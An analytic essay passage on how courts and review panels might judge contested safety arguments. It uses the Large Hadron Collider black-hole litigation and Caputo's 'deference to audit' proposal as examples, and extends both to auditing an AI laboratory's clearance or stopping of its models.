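The arithmetic is hardest to apply when the feared disaster is enormous and almost everyone who understands the subject works for one side. Both conditions held when CERN, an international physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash particles together at record energies. A few objectors feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN concluded in its own safety studies that the collider was safe.

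No court decided whether the studies were right. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) explains that CERN has immunity from lawsuits in its member states, and that a US court in Hawaii ruled that it lacked jurisdiction. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) asks what a judge should have done if one of these cases had gone ahead. According to Physics World, Johnson did not want to shut the collider down but saw grounds for questioning CERN's safety case, and thought courts must be willing to halt such an experiment if necessary.

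Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning gives a judge little help, because the risk estimate it uses assumes that the safety argument is sound. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people means eight deaths on average, which might seem acceptable for a major experiment. But if one in a thousand arguments of that kind contains a serious flaw, the chance of a flaw is a million times larger than the calculated risk, and the calculation does not cover what happens if there is one.

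Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine how likely the safety argument is to be mistaken. They can ask how settled the underlying theory is, whether the scientists worked carefully, and whether those scientists had reasons to prefer a reassuring answer. This takes much less physics than calculating how a black hole would behave. Johnson shares Judge Bazelon's doubts about judges who try to do science, but would have judges look beyond procedure, since a scientist can follow every required step and still have a stake in the result.

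CERN's assurances about black holes illustrate the method. Science 2.0 recounts that in 1999 physicists said no accelerator in the foreseeable future could create a black hole, but theoretical work published in 2001 suggested otherwise. The case for safety then had to rest on other grounds, such as the expectation that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. A judge might reasonably be uneasy when the reasons change but the conclusion doesn't, though scientists ought to revise their reasons when a theory changes. A stronger reassurance, which did not depend on what theorists thought in 1999, was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at even higher energies for billions of years.

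Physicists tend to resent this kind of review. Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC* calls the black-hole story nonsense and mentions a German woman whose suit failed and who had tried the same thing before. Johnson concedes that frivolous objectors could manipulate the courts. The risk is real because anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and no amount of evidence will be enough if the court treats the potential harm as unlimited. A court could require an objector to identify a specific weakness in the safety argument before asking the laboratory to respond.

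The collider's years of operation without harm don't show how large the risk was, because an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would also usually end well. An AI laboratory that clears its own model is in much the same position as CERN. If the people who wrote the clearance hold shares in the company, a panel has good reason to review it more closely than a decision by the same people to stop the model, which would go against their own interests.

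### Deference to an audit

Caputo proposes a different basis for trusting US agencies that use AI systems in decisions such as whether to grant disability benefits. He doubts that judges can tell whether such a system works, or that an agency's explanation of its output would reveal much. Under his *deference to audit*, the agency would have to keep a detailed file on the system, test its performance, try to make it fail, monitor it in use, and have an independent body check that it had met the required standards. If the agency did this, judges would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

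The idea could extend to threshold findings, though Caputo does not apply it to them. An outside body would check the authority's trial design, graders and record of past errors, and the panel would defer to findings made using the audited method.

Suppose, in the decision model, that such an audit leads the authority to correct its trial, so that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models instead of 20. About 89 per cent of its stops would then be right. If a wrongful release were ten times worse than a wrongful stop, the panel would need evidence favouring safety by about 77 to 1 before cancelling a stop. That much deference is reasonable if the audit reduced the errors. If the auditors only checked that the paperwork was complete, the authority would still wrongly flag 20 per cent of safe models, and a panel applying the 77 to 1 standard would demand four times as much evidence as it should.

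Much therefore depends on the auditors. Caputo warns that an agency's internal auditors may share its blind spots, and also wants government auditors outside the agency and a central body to examine the most important systems. A private laboratory has no such bodies overseeing it. If it pays a firm to audit it, the firm has a reason to be lenient.

Caputo takes seriously the most obvious objection, that audits add paperwork. He replies that checking work usually takes less work than doing it, and that AI systems could check every case instead of a sample. In the laboratory, a model could re-mark the work of all 60 beginners overnight. But a model from the same family as the one that first marked the work might repeat its mistakes, giving the panel only another reading of the same evidence. Caputo accepts that his proposal will fail if the work audits require grows as fast as the complexity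 of the systems they examine.
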